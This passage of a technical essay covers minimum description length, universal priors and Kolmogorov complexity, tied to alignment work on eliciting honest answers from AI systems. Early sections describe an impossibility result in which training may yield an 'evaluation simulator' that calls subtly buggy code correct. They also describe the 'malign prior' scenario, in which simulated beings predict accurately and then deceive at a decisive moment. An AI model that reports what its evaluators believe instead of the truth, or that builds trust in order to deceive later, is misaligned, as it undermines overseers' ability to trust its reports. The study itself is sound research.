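If those facts identify diamonds uniquely, the reporter doesn't need to encode the full definition, which saves bits. That saving, combined with the penalty on many predictors, might make the translator competitive even when the predictor is simple. But the family must exclude human simulators, because a procedure that predicts what a person would call a diamond also fits all the facts. If the family includes one, the search may find it first.

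### An impossibility theorem

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that a large class of training methods can't guarantee honest answers. They represent the world as a causal influence diagram, a network of variables with arrows from causes to effects and separate symbols for decisions and rewards. An honest agent gives the answer that is most probable according to its own model of the world, while an evaluation simulator gives the answer its evaluator would consider most probable.

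Suppose a human engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and an agent trains on those labels. The proof then works as follows.

1. Training rewards the agent when its answer matches the engineer's judgement.
2. The engineer makes no mistakes in training, so the true answers and the engineer's answers are the same there.
3. The honest agent and the evaluation simulator therefore both earn the highest possible reward.
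4. Outside the training set, some code contains bugs too subtle for the engineer. The honest agent reports them, and the evaluation simulator calls the code correct.
5. If the training method is indifferent between agents that perform optimally in training, it may produce the evaluation simulator.

The abstract applies the conclusion to every feedback-based method that depends only on behaviour, but the theorem is narrower because it assumes the indifference in step 5. Friedl and colleagues define a method as indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it might produce either one. A method that favours one of two equally successful agents doesn't meet this definition.

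A changed prior can therefore avoid the theorem if it gives the intended model a large enough lead. Christiano's first step aims only for a tie between the intended and instrumental models, and the theorem still applies to a tie. It no longer applies if the intended model has a strict lead and training always selects the most probable model that fits. If training selects models at random according to their probabilities, a 1,000-bit lead leaves the instrumental model a chance of about $2^{-1000}$, which is not zero but is negligible in practice.

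A companion theorem covers training data with mistakes. If the agent can learn to predict the evaluator's mistakes, then under some technical assumptions, every agent that performs optimally in training is an evaluation simulator. No prior can change which agents earn the highest reward. A prior could only make training favor a simpler model with a slightly lower reward. At the previous section's figure of 10 bits per mistake, a 1,000-bit lead in simplicity would outweigh fewer than 100 mistakes.

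The theorems don't establish whether any practical prior can favour the intended model. Friedl and colleagues define an agent by its policy in every situation, so two programs with the same behaviour count as one agent, and the proof doesn't use description length. They also assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables. The proof therefore leaves out the long translation between different descriptions of the world that puts the intended model at a disadvantage in Christiano's figures.

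## Does a fixed universal prior already contain these tricks?

Someone has to design a two-stage prior, which lets a hypothesis state a condition and leave a search to find the rest. Solomonoff's universal prior already contains such hypotheses because it covers every program, including those that consist of a condition and a search for whatever meets it.

### Descriptions by search

Suppose we want the smallest number above 1 that divides $2^{1061}-1$. A one-line program can look for it by trying 2, 3, 4 and so on. The answer has 143 digits, so the program is a much shorter description of the number than its digits are.

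If x is the first string that passes a test, K(x) is at most the length of the test plus a constant for the loop that tries strings in order. If x is the hundredth string to pass, the program must also contain the number 100.

In the ten-bit example of a two-stage prior, the intended first stage took 11 bits, and only the string b\* met its condition. The ordinary prior assigned 21 bits to the first stage and b\* together because it could specify b\* only by listing its ten digits. On a universal machine, a program can combine the same 11 bits with a routine that tries all 1,024 strings until one passes. The pair then takes 11 bits plus the length of the routine, which is the same for every condition.

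### The most that a designed prior can add

This is a case of a general bound. For any computable probability distribution Q and any string x,

$$K(x) \le -\log_2 Q(x) + K(Q) + c.$$

K(Q) is the length of the shortest program that computes Q's probabilities, and c depends only on the reference machine. The proof builds a program for x from three parts.

1. A fixed routine turns any computable distribution into a prefix code by cutting up the interval from 0 to 1, as in the first section.
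2. The shortest program for Q tells the routine which distribution to use.
3. The codeword for x, which has about $-\log_2 Q(x)$ bits, tells it which string to print.

If K(Q) and c add up to 600 bits, Q can't make any hypothesis more than 600 bits shorter than it is on the reference machine, but it can make a hypothesis and its rivals far longer.

Now let Q be a two-stage prior with finitely many parameter settings and a check that always finishes. Q is computable because running the check on every possible second stage gives the pass rate. The constant then covers the original prior, the check and the instructions for redrawing, none of which depend on the hypothesis.

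We can show this more directly. Suppose the instructions for the two-stage procedure take s bits. As with the translator in the second section, the chance that a random program begins with them is $2^{-s}$. The procedure then uses further coin tosses to draw a once and b repeatedly. The universal prior therefore gives every pair at least $2^{-s}$ times its two-stage probability.

In the ten-bit example, a typical run of this kind uses about 10,000 tosses, nearly all of them on failed draws. Each program is therefore very long, but together they contribute as much as one program of 11 + s bits. The coding theorem then implies that a single short program also exists.

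Christiano's version needs one adjustment, because his check refers to the inputs in the training set. If the universal prior has to describe those inputs, the constant could include the trillion bits of video in the last section's example. It is fairer to supply the inputs to both priors without counting their bits, since the model doesn't have to predict them. The constant is then small again, but the attacker's check on the second halves of the videos also takes just as few bits under the universal prior. The universal prior therefore includes both the intended model's saving in bits and the attacks on it.

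### Checks that never finish

Hubinger's repair runs the check on all possible inputs. If there are infinitely many inputs, no finite run can confirm that the heads always agree, so a program that waits for confirmation will never accept a second stage.

The universal prior can still make use of disagreements. If both heads always produce an answer, a search through the inputs will find any disagreement in finite time. A program can therefore contain the discount, rounded down to a whole number of bits i. It tries more and more inputs and discards each second stage that fails. Once the remaining second stages have a total probability of at most $2^{-i}$, it stops and uses a code for those alone. Rounding loses at most one bit. Stating a discount of 10,000 bits takes 29 bits in Grünwald's simple code for whole numbers, so the universal prior still provides nearly all of the discount.

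The argument doesn't hold if the heads can run forever on some inputs, because a failure might then never show, or if the second stage comes from an uncomputable prior, such as the universal prior itself. Neither problem arises for a neural network of fixed size with an ordinary prior on its weights, but both can arise in a search over arbitrary programs.

Outside those cases, and with no limit on computing time, a two-stage prior can add only a constant number of bits to what the universal prior already allows. A constant of a few hundred bits is small next to Christiano's 10,000-bit discount, though it could still decide between two nearly tied hypotheses.

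Christiano himself wrote that a simplicity prior could specify the first stage and use the agreement of the heads to compress the second, but that "the decompression is very expensive". The trained model would have to solve a hard search problem whenever someone used it. With a pass rate of $2^{-10{,}000}$, finding a second stage that passes by random trial would take about $2^{10{,}000}$ attempts. His two-stage prior moves the search out of the trained model and into the training process.

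### Factors and products

Time-bounded complexity, $K^t(x)$, is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. It can be much larger than K(x), and factoring is the standard example.

The product of two randomly chosen 1,024-bit primes has about 2,048 bits, and specifying it takes roughly 2,000. A short program can recover both factors from the product by trying every divisor, so without a time limit, specifying the factors as well adds only a constant number of bits.

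Nobody knows a short program that factors the product quickly. Don Coppersmith showed in 1996 that a fast program can recover both factors if it also receives half the digits of one of them, which is 512 bits here, so stating the product and then the factors takes about 2,500 bits with his method. Stating the factors first takes about 2,000, because a short program can then multiply them quickly to get the product.

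Without time limits, the chain rule makes the two orders equal, up to a small error. The rule's classical proof relies on exhaustive search, as Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations*. Suppose the shortest program for a pair (x, y) has m bits.

1. Given y, run all programs of up to m bits in parallel and list every string that one of them prints together with y. Since x is on this list, its position is enough to identify it.
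2. If the list has $2^l$ entries, the position takes l bits.
3. There are only about $2^m$ programs, so at most about $2^{m-l}$ strings can have lists that long. Specifying y as one of them takes about m − l bits.
4. The two lengths add up to about m, the length for the pair.

For the primes, m is about 2,000, so the proof may have to run $2^{2000}$ programs. A time limit rules that out.

In the factoring example, a hypothesis can avoid the search by stating the factors first. There is no such shortcut for Christiano's translator and people if neither is easy to compute from the other. A two-stage prior can add most to a time-bounded one in cases like this.

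### One-way functions

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert for typical inputs. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but most modern cryptography depends on them.

If one-way functions exist, the chain rule fails for time-bounded complexity. *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) credits this result to Longpré and Watanabe (1992) and Longpré and Mocas (1993). *Optimal Coding for Randomized Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications* (2024) proves a version for programs that may use random bits, by considering pairs (x, f(x)), where f is a one-way function and x is chosen at random.

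In the simplest case, f never gives two inputs the same output. For a random x of 1,000 bits, the pair (x, f(x)) has a complexity of about 1,000 bits, since f(x) can be computed quickly from x. So does f(x) alone, because there are as many outputs as inputs. If the chain rule held with an error of 30 bits, some fast program of about 30 bits would recover x from f(x). There are only about a billion such programs, so an attacker could run them all and check which result gives f(x). For longer inputs, the error grows with the logarithm of the length, so the number of programs would stay manageable and f would not be one-way.

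The connection also works in the other direction. In 2023, Hirahara, Ilango and colleagues proved that one-way functions exist exactly when the chain rule fails on average for a randomised form of time-bounded complexity. Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, had already shown that one-way functions exist exactly when $K^t$ is mildly hard to compute on average, meaning every efficient algorithm gets it wrong for at least a small share of strings.

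This affects how Hubinger calculates the length of the two-headed model, which is by adding the length of the world model to the extra length of each head given the world model. He notes in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* that this sum is exact only with unlimited computing power, and that one-way functions reduce it to an inequality. He hopes the equality roughly holds for neural networks, because the heads would sit near the end of the network and use what the world model has computed. That is plausible for heads that simply read off an answer, but less so when the world model represents people neuron by neuron, which is Hubinger's own example of a model whose meanings may be hard to extract.

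### Adding a penalty for time

A speed prior doesn't impose a fixed time limit but makes slow programs less probable. The usual penalty, which Leonid Levin introduced, adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program:

$$Kt(x) = \min_{p,\,t}\{\,|p| + \lceil\log_2 t\rceil : p \text{ prints } x \text{ within } t \text{ steps}\,\}.$$

Each doubling of the running time therefore adds one bit. Given the 2,048-bit product, the known ways of getting its factors compare roughly as follows.

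| Method | Extra information | Penalty for time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every divisor | 0 | More than 1,000 | More than 1,000 |
| Best known general factoring algorithm | 0 | About 112 | About 112 |
| Use half the digits of one factor | 512 | A few dozen | About 550 |
| Divide by a factor written out in full | 1,024 | About 20 | About 1,040 |

The 112 comes from NIST, the US standards agency, which estimates that factoring a product of this size takes about $2^{112}$ operations. The table leaves out the fixed length of each routine.

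The same penalty cancels the discount if the second stage is found by blind search. If a share r of second stages passes, finding one takes about 1/r attempts, which adds $-\log_2 r$ bits for time, the same amount as the discount. In Christiano's figures, the two-headed model would gain a discount of 10,000 bits through agreement and incur a penalty of about 10,000 for the search. It would keep part of the discount only if the search were faster than trying second stages at random.

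The chain rule fails for Kt even without assumptions about one-way functions. Goldberg and colleagues attribute the proof to Ronneburger (2004) and report that others have extended it to programs that use random bits.

They also study a measure that is closer to Christiano's prior. It uses nondeterministic programs, which can guess extra bits that don't count toward their length. Every guess must lead the program to print either x or a failure message, and at least one must lead to x. The measure is the program's length plus the logarithm of the time one attempt takes. A program can guess a factor and confirm it with a single division, so the factors add very little to the measure once the product is known.

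Like a two-stage prior, this measure counts the bits needed to state and check a condition but leaves out the difficulty of finding something that meets it, though only this measure requires the program to specify a single answer. Goldberg and colleagues prove that the chain rule holds on average for randomised versions of the measure, up to small errors, if an efficient process generates the pairs. They also give evidence that the rule fails for some pairs. If it always held, certain problems that seem to need exponential time would belong to much easier classes, which they consider unlikely.

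### Reasoners inside a hypothesis

The most far-reaching argument that a hypothesis could exploit a fixed universal prior involves programs that contain intelligent beings. Christiano made it in 2016, and Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) sets it out in more detail.

1. Someone uses the universal prior to predict a stream of data, perhaps from a camera, and bases important decisions on the predictions.
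2. A direct hypothesis describes the laws of physics and then picks out this camera from everything else in the universe. Picking it out takes many bits.
3. Another program simulates a different, very simple universe and reads its output from some location there. The universal prior has no penalty for running time, so the simulation can continue until intelligent life evolves.
4. Some of those beings may work out that people elsewhere rely on universal priors. They could identify the important decisions, simulate the data behind them and write matching predictions wherever a short program would be likely to read.
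5. After predicting correctly for long enough to gain weight, they could change the predictions at a decisive moment.

This is another description by search. The program doesn't contain the camera's location or the plan to deceive, because its inhabitants work out both.

Xu's guesses add up to a saving of about 30 to 40 bits. He supposes that the beings care only about universes whose reference machine makes their own universe especially simple, which are between one in a million and one in a billion. Concentrating on those saves 20 to 30 bits, and ignoring all but one decision in a thousand saves another 10. In the comments on *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Christiano says that a civilisation need not be fully committed, since trying with a probability of 1% would add only about 7 bits.

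These savings are small compared with the remaining uncertainty. Xu estimates the simple universe at 10 to 1,000 bytes (80 to 8,000 bits), and nobody has a good estimate of how many bits the direct hypothesis needs to pick out a camera.

A critic in the same exchange objects that the beings can't see which parts of their universe the program reads. The critic's example has $3^{80}$ possible output rules, so guessing the right one would be like guessing 127 bits. Christiano replies that a camera's recordings also need a complicated output rule, and that a civilisation could write to many simple channels at once.

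Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, takes the argument more seriously than he used to because Solomonoff's predictor doesn't expect to be part of the world it predicts. But he says the argument requires another universe that is simple, produces life fairly early and has computing power to spare, with inhabitants who care about influencing other universes. The hypothesis that they interfere also loses probability whenever an expected interference doesn't happen. He guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice.'"

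A speed prior might help, since simulating a whole universe takes a very long time. Xu cites Hubinger's reply that even a fast program could run slower ones inside it and so still allow such beings. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, thinks Solomonoff's prior isn't essential to the argument. If he is right, counting bits differently would not be enough to answer it.

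## How should model selection treat two encodings of the same hypothesis?

An analyst has a record of ten coin tosses, seven of them heads, and wants to know whether the coin is fair. If it is, each toss takes one bit and the record takes 10 bits. The alternative is that the coin lands heads with some unknown probability p. To find a code length for this alternative, the analyst needs a prior over p, and a flat one, which treats all values between 0 and 1 alike, seems to favour nothing. The average probability of the record is then

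$$\int_0^1 p^7(1-p)^3\,dp = \frac{1}{1320},$$

which is equivalent to 10.37 bits, so the fair coin wins.

A second analyst describes the same coins by q = p², the chance that two tosses both land heads, and puts a flat prior on q. The average probability of the record is now 1/990, or 9.95 bits, so the unknown-bias hypothesis wins. A third analyst puts a flat prior on the chance that two tosses both land tails and gets 10.95 bits.

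All three considered the same set of coins and calculated correctly. They disagree because a prior that is flat on p² is not flat on p. A flat prior on p² gives three quarters of the probability to coins that favour heads, while a flat prior on p gives them half.

With a single parameter, the disagreement is small. The second prior is never more than twice as dense as the first, so it can't save more than one bit, however long the record. For 70 heads in 100 tosses, the fair coin takes 100 bits, while the unknown bias takes 91.3 under the first prior and 90.8 under the second, so both analysts reject the fair coin. But a model with a thousand such parameters, each with an estimate near 0.7, could save almost 500 bits by squaring them all.

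Changing the parameter can also change which coin looks best under the same prior. After the ten tosses, the second analyst's probability density peaks at q = 0.49, which corresponds to p = 0.7. If we convert that density to p, it peaks at 0.727. The peak moves because a density is a probability per unit of the parameter, and the conversion changes the units. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) points out that the negative logarithm of a density is not a code length for an exact parameter value.

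### Two codes that don't depend on the parameter

Harold Jeffreys proposed a prior in the 1940s that gives the same result whichever parameter the analyst uses. Its density is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, so it is higher where neighbouring values are easier to tell apart. For a coin, the density is

$$\frac{1}{\pi\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

If a new parameter spreads a range of coin biases evenly over an interval three times as wide, values a given distance apart become harder to distinguish, and the square root of the Fisher information falls to a third. The density of the Jeffreys prior is proportional to that square root, so the range keeps the same total probability.

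| Prior | Share for p between 0.5 and 0.6 | Share for p between 0.9 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat on p | 10% | 10% |
| Flat on p² | 11% | 19% |
| Jeffreys | 6.4% | 20.5% |

The Jeffreys prior gives more weight to coins with biases near 0 or 1 because they are easier to tell apart. A coin that never lands tails differs noticeably from one that lands tails a tenth of the time, while coins with biases of 0.5 and 0.6 produce similar records. Under this prior, the record with seven heads takes 10.84 bits to encode.

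Normalised maximum likelihood, or NML, uses no prior on p. The coin that fits the record best has p = 0.7 and would encode it in 8.81 bits. However, lengths computed this way don't form a code, because each record uses its own best coin. The probabilities that the 1,024 possible records get from their own best coins add up to 4.66, and the Kraft inequality allows at most 1. Dividing each probability by 4.66 corrects this and adds 2.22 bits to every length, so our record takes 11.03 bits.

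The choice of parameter doesn't affect this calculation. The coin that best fits seven heads in ten flips gives the record the same probability whether the analyst describes it as p = 0.7 or as q = 0.49, where q = p².

| Code | 7 heads, 3 tails | 10 heads | 10 tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Flat on p | 10.37 | 3.46 | 3.46 |
| Flat on p² | 9.95 | 2.58 | 6.04 |
| Jeffreys | 10.84 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
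| NML | 11.03 | 2.22 | 2.22 |

NML takes 2.22 bits more than the best coin on every record. Any other code for unknown coins exceeds the best coin's length by more than that on at least one record. *Description length of canonical and microcanonical models* (2023) describes NML as the unique code that minimizes this worst-case excess. The flat prior on p² gives our record a shorter code than NML does, but it takes 6.04 bits for ten tails, compared with NML's 2.22.

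The table's lengths include the bits that encode the order of the tosses. *Introduction to minimum message length inference* (2022) gives an NML length of 4.13 bits for three successes in ten, because that length covers only the number of successes. The other 6.91 bits specify which of the 120 possible orders occurred. Leaving out the order shortens the fair coin's description by the same 6.91 bits, so the difference between the two lengths doesn't change.

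MDL and Bayesian model selection agree more closely as data accumulate. According to *Minimum Description Length codes are critical* (2018), the MDL penalty for large samples equals the Bayesian penalty under a Jeffreys prior for a broad group of models that includes coin flips and bell curves.

Minimum message length, a related method, allows any prior but multiplies its density by the width of an uncertainty region around the estimate. A change of parameter alters the density and the width in opposite directions, so their product stays the same, which is why *Minimum message length inference of the Poisson and geometric models* (2017) calls the method invariant. This holds only if the analyst converts the prior along with the parameter, and someone who declares a new flat prior after each change will still get a different answer.

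### Counting distinguishable distributions

The logarithm of the 4.66 in the NML calculation is the parametric complexity, which Grünwald explains as roughly the logarithm of the number of distributions in the model that could be told apart using the data.

For example, a model containing only two coins, with biases of 0.50 and 0.51, has a complexity of just 0.035 bits for ten tosses, because ten tosses can hardly distinguish the coins. A single coin would have a complexity of zero. With 100,000 tosses, the two coins are almost perfectly distinguishable and the complexity is almost one bit, the length of a message identifying the coin. If the analyst lists the same coin twice under different names, the complexity is zero at every sample size, because no data could distinguish the two entries.

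In the late 1990s, Vijay Balasubramanian developed a geometric version of this idea, which In Jae Myung and colleagues later brought to psychologists choosing between models of behaviour. They treat a model as a curved surface on which every point is a probability distribution and the Fisher information measures distance. For k parameters and a large sample of n observations, the complexity is approximately

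$$\frac{k}{2}\log_2\frac{n}{2\pi} + \log_2 \int \sqrt{\det I(\theta)}\,d\theta.$$

The integral is the surface's total volume, which *Higher-order asymptotics for the parametric complexity* (2015) calls the Fisher information volume. The first term divides that volume into cells that shrink as the sample grows, and the number of cells is the number of distinguishable distributions.

Counting distinguishable distributions can separate models that have the same number of parameters. Suppose a coin is tossed 10,000 times, and one model allows every bias from 0 to 1 while another allows only biases from 0.5 to 0.6. Both have one parameter, so BIC penalizes each by 6.6 bits. But the first has about 126 distinguishable biases and the second about 9, so their complexities, the base-2 logarithms of these counts, are 7.0 and 3.2 bits. An analyst who had good reason beforehand to expect a bias in the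 narrower range could use the second model and get a penalty almost four bits smaller.

A model's volume, which counts the distinguishable curves it contains, doesn't change if the analyst squares a parameter. The one-parameter formula that can fit any scatter plot is complex by this measure, because it contains a distinguishable curve for nearly every possible data set.

### Scoring one prediction at a time

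Prequential coding avoids describing the parameter. Philip Dawid introduced the term, short for "predictive sequential", in 1984. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) sets out the procedure's three steps for labelled data.

1. Predict the next observation from those already seen.
2. Encode it with minus the logarithm of the probability the prediction gave it.
3. Update the predictor and repeat.

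The receiver decodes each observation in turn and updates an identical predictor, so the sender never transmits a parameter.

For the coin, the predictor needs a rule for turning past tosses into a probability. Using the plain frequency of heads fails at once. After one heads it predicts heads with certainty, and the first tails takes infinitely many bits. Laplace's rule adds one imaginary heads and one imaginary tails, so after h heads in m tosses it predicts heads with probability (h + 1)/(m + 2). If the seven heads come first, they get a combined probability of

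$$\frac12\cdot\frac23\cdot\frac34\cdot\frac45\cdot\frac56\cdot\frac67\cdot\frac78 = \frac18,$$

and the three tails then get 1/9, 2/10 and 3/11. The product is 1/1320, exactly what the flat prior on p gave. Adding half a toss of each kind instead of a whole one gives the Jeffreys result, 10.84 bits. The choice of prior has become a choice of imaginary tosses.

Both rules give the same total for any order of the tosses, but the order can change the total if the predictor updates less often. Suppose the analyst predicts the first five tosses with probability one half and applies Laplace's rule only once, before the last five. If the first five include three heads, the total is 9.45 bits, and the unknown bias beats the fair coin. If all five are heads, the total is 13.87 bits, and the fair coin does much better. This matters for neural networks because researchers usually retrain them only after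 each block of data.

### What these methods leave open

Like Akaike's theorem, the three methods take the list of models as given. The analyst can't use them to decide whether the list should include models in which a coin's bias changes with the weather.

*Introduction to minimum message length inference* notes that the NML normaliser is also infinite for many kinds of model. For a bell curve with a known width and an unknown centre, there are infinitely many distinguishable centres. The analyst can restrict the centre to a range, but each doubling of the range adds about one bit to the code length, so choosing the range is much like choosing a prior. The Jeffreys prior fails in the same case because it is flat over the whole number line and can't add up to 1.

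Even for a coin, the NML normaliser depends on data that never occurred. Suppose the third tails came on the tenth toss. If the analyst had planned to toss ten times, the normaliser is 4.66. If the analyst had planned to stop at the third tails, the number of tosses had no upper limit, and the normaliser is infinite. The observed tosses and the coin's possible biases are the same under both plans. Anyone who reports an NML length therefore has to state the plan, and making up a plan afterwards would be another way to game the comparison.

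Parametric complexity can also be hard to compute. *Higher-order asymptotics for the parametric complexity* points out that the direct sum has $2^{100}$ terms for a model that predicts 100 yes-or-no outcomes from other variables.

The models also need prior probabilities. The comparison between the fair coin and the unknown bias gave the two models equal weight. An analyst who thinks fair coins are a thousand times as common should add ten bits to the unknown bias's length relative to the fair coin's, which is larger than any difference between the codes in the table.

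### Counting the prior and the architecture

If a prior can favour a hypothesis, one remedy is to include the prior's own description in the total complexity. Duersch and Catanach (2021) do this in *Parsimonious Inference*. They write each prior and its architecture (the structure of the model it applies to) as a string of symbols and give shorter strings more probability, as Solomonoff did for programs.

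In the coin example, the second analyst would have to add the bits needed to specify "squared". If that takes three bits, the second analyst's total rises from 9.95 to 12.95 bits, and the first analyst's total of 10.37 bits is again the shorter one. A prior concentrated near 0.7 would encode the data in even fewer bits, but the analyst would have to add bits to specify 0.7.

Their objective penalises a model for the information in the prior's description and for the information gained about the parameters when the data update that prior. It rewards the model for the information that the updated model provides about the observed labels. An elaborate prior increases the first penalty and an unsuitable prior increases the second, so an analyst can't eliminate either penalty by shifting it into the other.

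Duersch and Catanach illustrate the problem by fitting polynomials of degree 20 to only 12 points. They tried two ways of deciding when to stop fitting: holding out one point at a time, and using 1,000 extra points from the true source. Both produced curves that followed the 12 points too closely. Their own method found much simpler curves among the same polynomials.

The strings still need an interpreter, and one whose basic parameter is q would give the second analyst's prior the shorter description. Duersch and Catanach propose weighting a list of interpreters by how briefly they can simulate one another. This is close to Müller's random walk over computers, but a finite list avoids his negative result, which concerns the set of all universal computers. They acknowledge that this moves the subjectivity to the choice of list. That choice hardly matters for the coin, because translating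 between p and q takes a few symbols, but it would matter if the list included an interpreter with a favourite hypothesis built in.

### The weakest hypothesis instead of the shortest

In *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, Michael Timothy Bennett (2023) argues that a learner should give up description length as a criterion and choose the hypothesis that rules out as little as possible while still fitting the known cases.

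He starts with a vocabulary of basic facts that can be true or false. A statement is a set of facts that can all be true together, and its extension is the set of all statements that include it. A statement's weakness is the size of its extension. In one of his examples, two of the six possible statements about the world contain the fact z, and four contain both j and k. The hypothesis "z" is shorter than "j and k" but stronger, because it allows two possibilities instead of four. Both fit the known cases, so we would choose "z" if we preferred the shorter hypothesis and "j and k" if we preferred the weaker one.

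The proof that weakness is the better guide works as follows.

1. A hypothesis fits a known task, and the learner wants it to work for a wider task that contains the known one.
2. There are N statements outside the known situations. The wider task might count any combination of them as correct, which gives $2^N$ possible wider tasks.
3. A hypothesis that allows m of those N statements works for $2^m$ of the tasks.
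4. If all wider tasks are equally likely, the hypothesis succeeds with probability $2^{m-N}$. Each extra statement it allows doubles that chance.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth step. If every combination is equally likely, a learner can't use the known cases to tell which new statements are correct, and can only try to exclude as few as possible. People who favour short hypotheses usually do so because they expect new cases to follow the same rules as old ones.

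Bennett also tested the idea on binary addition and multiplication. Each task had 16 eight-bit strings, with four bits for the input and four for the output, and the program had to predict one missing bit. It used some of the strings as examples to build two hypotheses, the weakest and the shortest. A trial counted as a success only if the hypothesis reproduced all 16 strings. He ran between 75 and 256 trials for each number of examples.

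| Operation | Examples seen | Weakest succeeded | Shortest succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6 | 11% | 10% |
| Addition | 10 | 27% | 13% |
| Addition | 14 | 68% | 24% |
| Multiplication | 6 | 5% | 1% |
| Multiplication | 10 | 16% | 8% |
| Multiplication | 14 | 46% | 21% |

According to the abstract, the weakest hypothesis generalised at 1.1 to 5 times the rate of the shortest. Both ends of that range come from trials with six examples, where successes were rare. The 1% represents at most two or three successes. The results with 14 examples are stronger evidence because their gaps are much larger than the margins of error. They also go beyond the theorem, because addition and multiplication are regular tasks, not random combinations of statements.

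But the experiment compares weakness with only one kind of description length, the number of facts in a statement. A different hypothesis could be shortest under another encoding, and tasks with 16 strings are weak evidence about larger problems.

Weakness can also depend on the encoding. If one hypothesis implies another, as "z" implies "j and k" in Bennett's example, the implied one is weaker in any vocabulary that can express both, and at least as probable under any prior. If neither implies the other, adding a fact to the vocabulary can reverse their order. Suppose A allows four possibilities and B allows three others. A new fact that splits each of B's possibilities in two, but none of A's, gives B six and makes it the weaker hypothesis, although what either implies about the original facts hasn't changed. Bennett fixes the vocabulary in advance and notes that the choice of vocabulary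 affects which tasks a learner can handle.

### How much the code matters for neural networks

A neural network can have millions of parameters, so a small change in the number of bits used for each can have a large effect on the total. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) compared several codes on two standard image sets, MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (50,000 small photographs in ten categories). The sender has to transmit the labels to a receiver who already has the images, using a network if that saves bits.

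| Code | MNIST, thousands of bits | CIFAR-10, thousands of bits |
|---|---|---|
| No network | 199 | 166 |
| Network with 32 bits per weight | More than 8,600 | More than 428,000 |
| Network with compressed weights | More than 400 | More than 14,000 |
| Variational code | 22.2 | 89.0 |
| Prequential code | 4.10 | 45.3 |

The second and third rows count only the weights. The variational code, a form of bits-back coding, describes each weight only as precisely as necessary. Blier and Ollivier's text gives the variational code's MNIST result as 24.1 instead of 22.2.

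Whether a network compresses the CIFAR-10 labels depends on the code. With 32 bits per weight, the description using a network is over 2,500 times as long as a list of the labels. With the prequential code, it is 27% as long as the list. The rows don't all describe the same network, since Blier and Ollivier chose the best one for each of the last two codes. But the networks in the third and fifth rows both classified 93.3% of the test images correctly, and the description lengths in those rows differ by a factor of more than 300.

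For ordinary statistical models with large samples, the two-part, Bayesian and prequential codes agree to within a constant. Blier and Ollivier note that neural networks satisfy none of the usual conditions for this. The prequential code also has a weakness: large networks predict badly at first, which lengthens the code. On CIFAR-10, their best network began to predict labels better than chance after about 1,000 images but needed 5,000 to make up for its early losses. Switching between models during training reduces this delay.

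They also describe a useful check on any code, which is to replace the labels with random ones. A network can still memorise random labels perfectly, but no code can compress them by more than a few bits, except by rare luck. The variational code passed this check, since its length for random labels settled at that of a plain list. A method that appears to compress random labels has left part of the description out of its count.

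Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) encode every weight as a fraction in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*. The weight 0.1 is 1/10, while the smaller weight 0.02234 is 1117/50,000. In Grünwald's simple code for whole numbers, plus one bit for the sign, these fractions take 13 and 57 bits. Standard penalties would be lower for the second weight because they depend only on its size.

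They started with small networks that solved language tasks perfectly, such as producing some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. They then continued to train one of these by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps. The encoding of its weights grew from 274 bits to 5,524, while its error on test strings rose only from 0.1% to 0.2% above the theoretical minimum. Training had replaced short fractions with long ones that worked almost identically, so the measured length grew twentyfold though the hypothesis barely changed.

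Abudy and colleagues then searched for networks that minimised the total description length, using random changes and selection because gradient descent can't handle their encoding. These networks came closer to the ideal predictions on test strings than those selected with standard penalties. The method didn't choose a perfect solution in every task, although Abudy and colleagues say that it selects perfect solutions over approximations. For nested brackets of two kinds, the search replaced a perfect 579-bit network with a 327-bit one whose test error was 2% above the minimum. This was the right choice by the method's standard, because the smaller network added only about 9 bits to the encoding of the training data. All these tasks are small, and the search began with a perfect network available.

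A measured length can also be far too long because nobody has found the short description. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) trained Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to decide whether a string contains an odd number of ones. They used the same variational code throughout.

| How the network got its starting weights | Bits for the model | Training accuracy | Accuracy on strings unlike the training data |
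|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2.8 million | 100% | 60.4% |
| By hand | 870 | 100% | 100% |

The code strongly favours the second network, but training from random weights never found it. The two networks compute different functions, so encoding alone doesn't explain the gap. Still, the gap shows that a successful network's length of 2.8 million bits is poor evidence of how short a solution to the task can be.

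Shaw and colleagues also prove that some codes for Transformers are as short as any other two-part code, up to a constant, as the networks' size and running time grow without limit. The constant is the same kind as in the invariance theorem, and they acknowledge that it becomes negligible only for complex data. Standard methods can come close to such a code if they round the weights, share them across all layers and adjust the length of the part that stores the program. Without these steps, the code's length grows with the size of the network even if the network computes a simple function.

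More recent work tries to separate the model's length from the total prequential length. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) measures the extra bits a learner used before its predictions stopped improving. This is the area under the training loss curve and above the final loss. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, call that area a simple heuristic and prefer a stricter measure that compares a teacher network with a student. They also argue that, for learners with limited computing power, the amount of information in data depends on its order. For instance, language models learn English better from left to right than in reverse.

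In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) define prequential regret as the prequential code length of the training labels minus their code length under the final network. They prove that, under certain conditions, the average regret is at least the description length of the trained weights, using a code based on how often training produces each set of weights. Across 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the generalisation gap, the amount by which a network does worse on new images than on training images. An earlier estimate of the information in the weights had a correlation of only 0.25.

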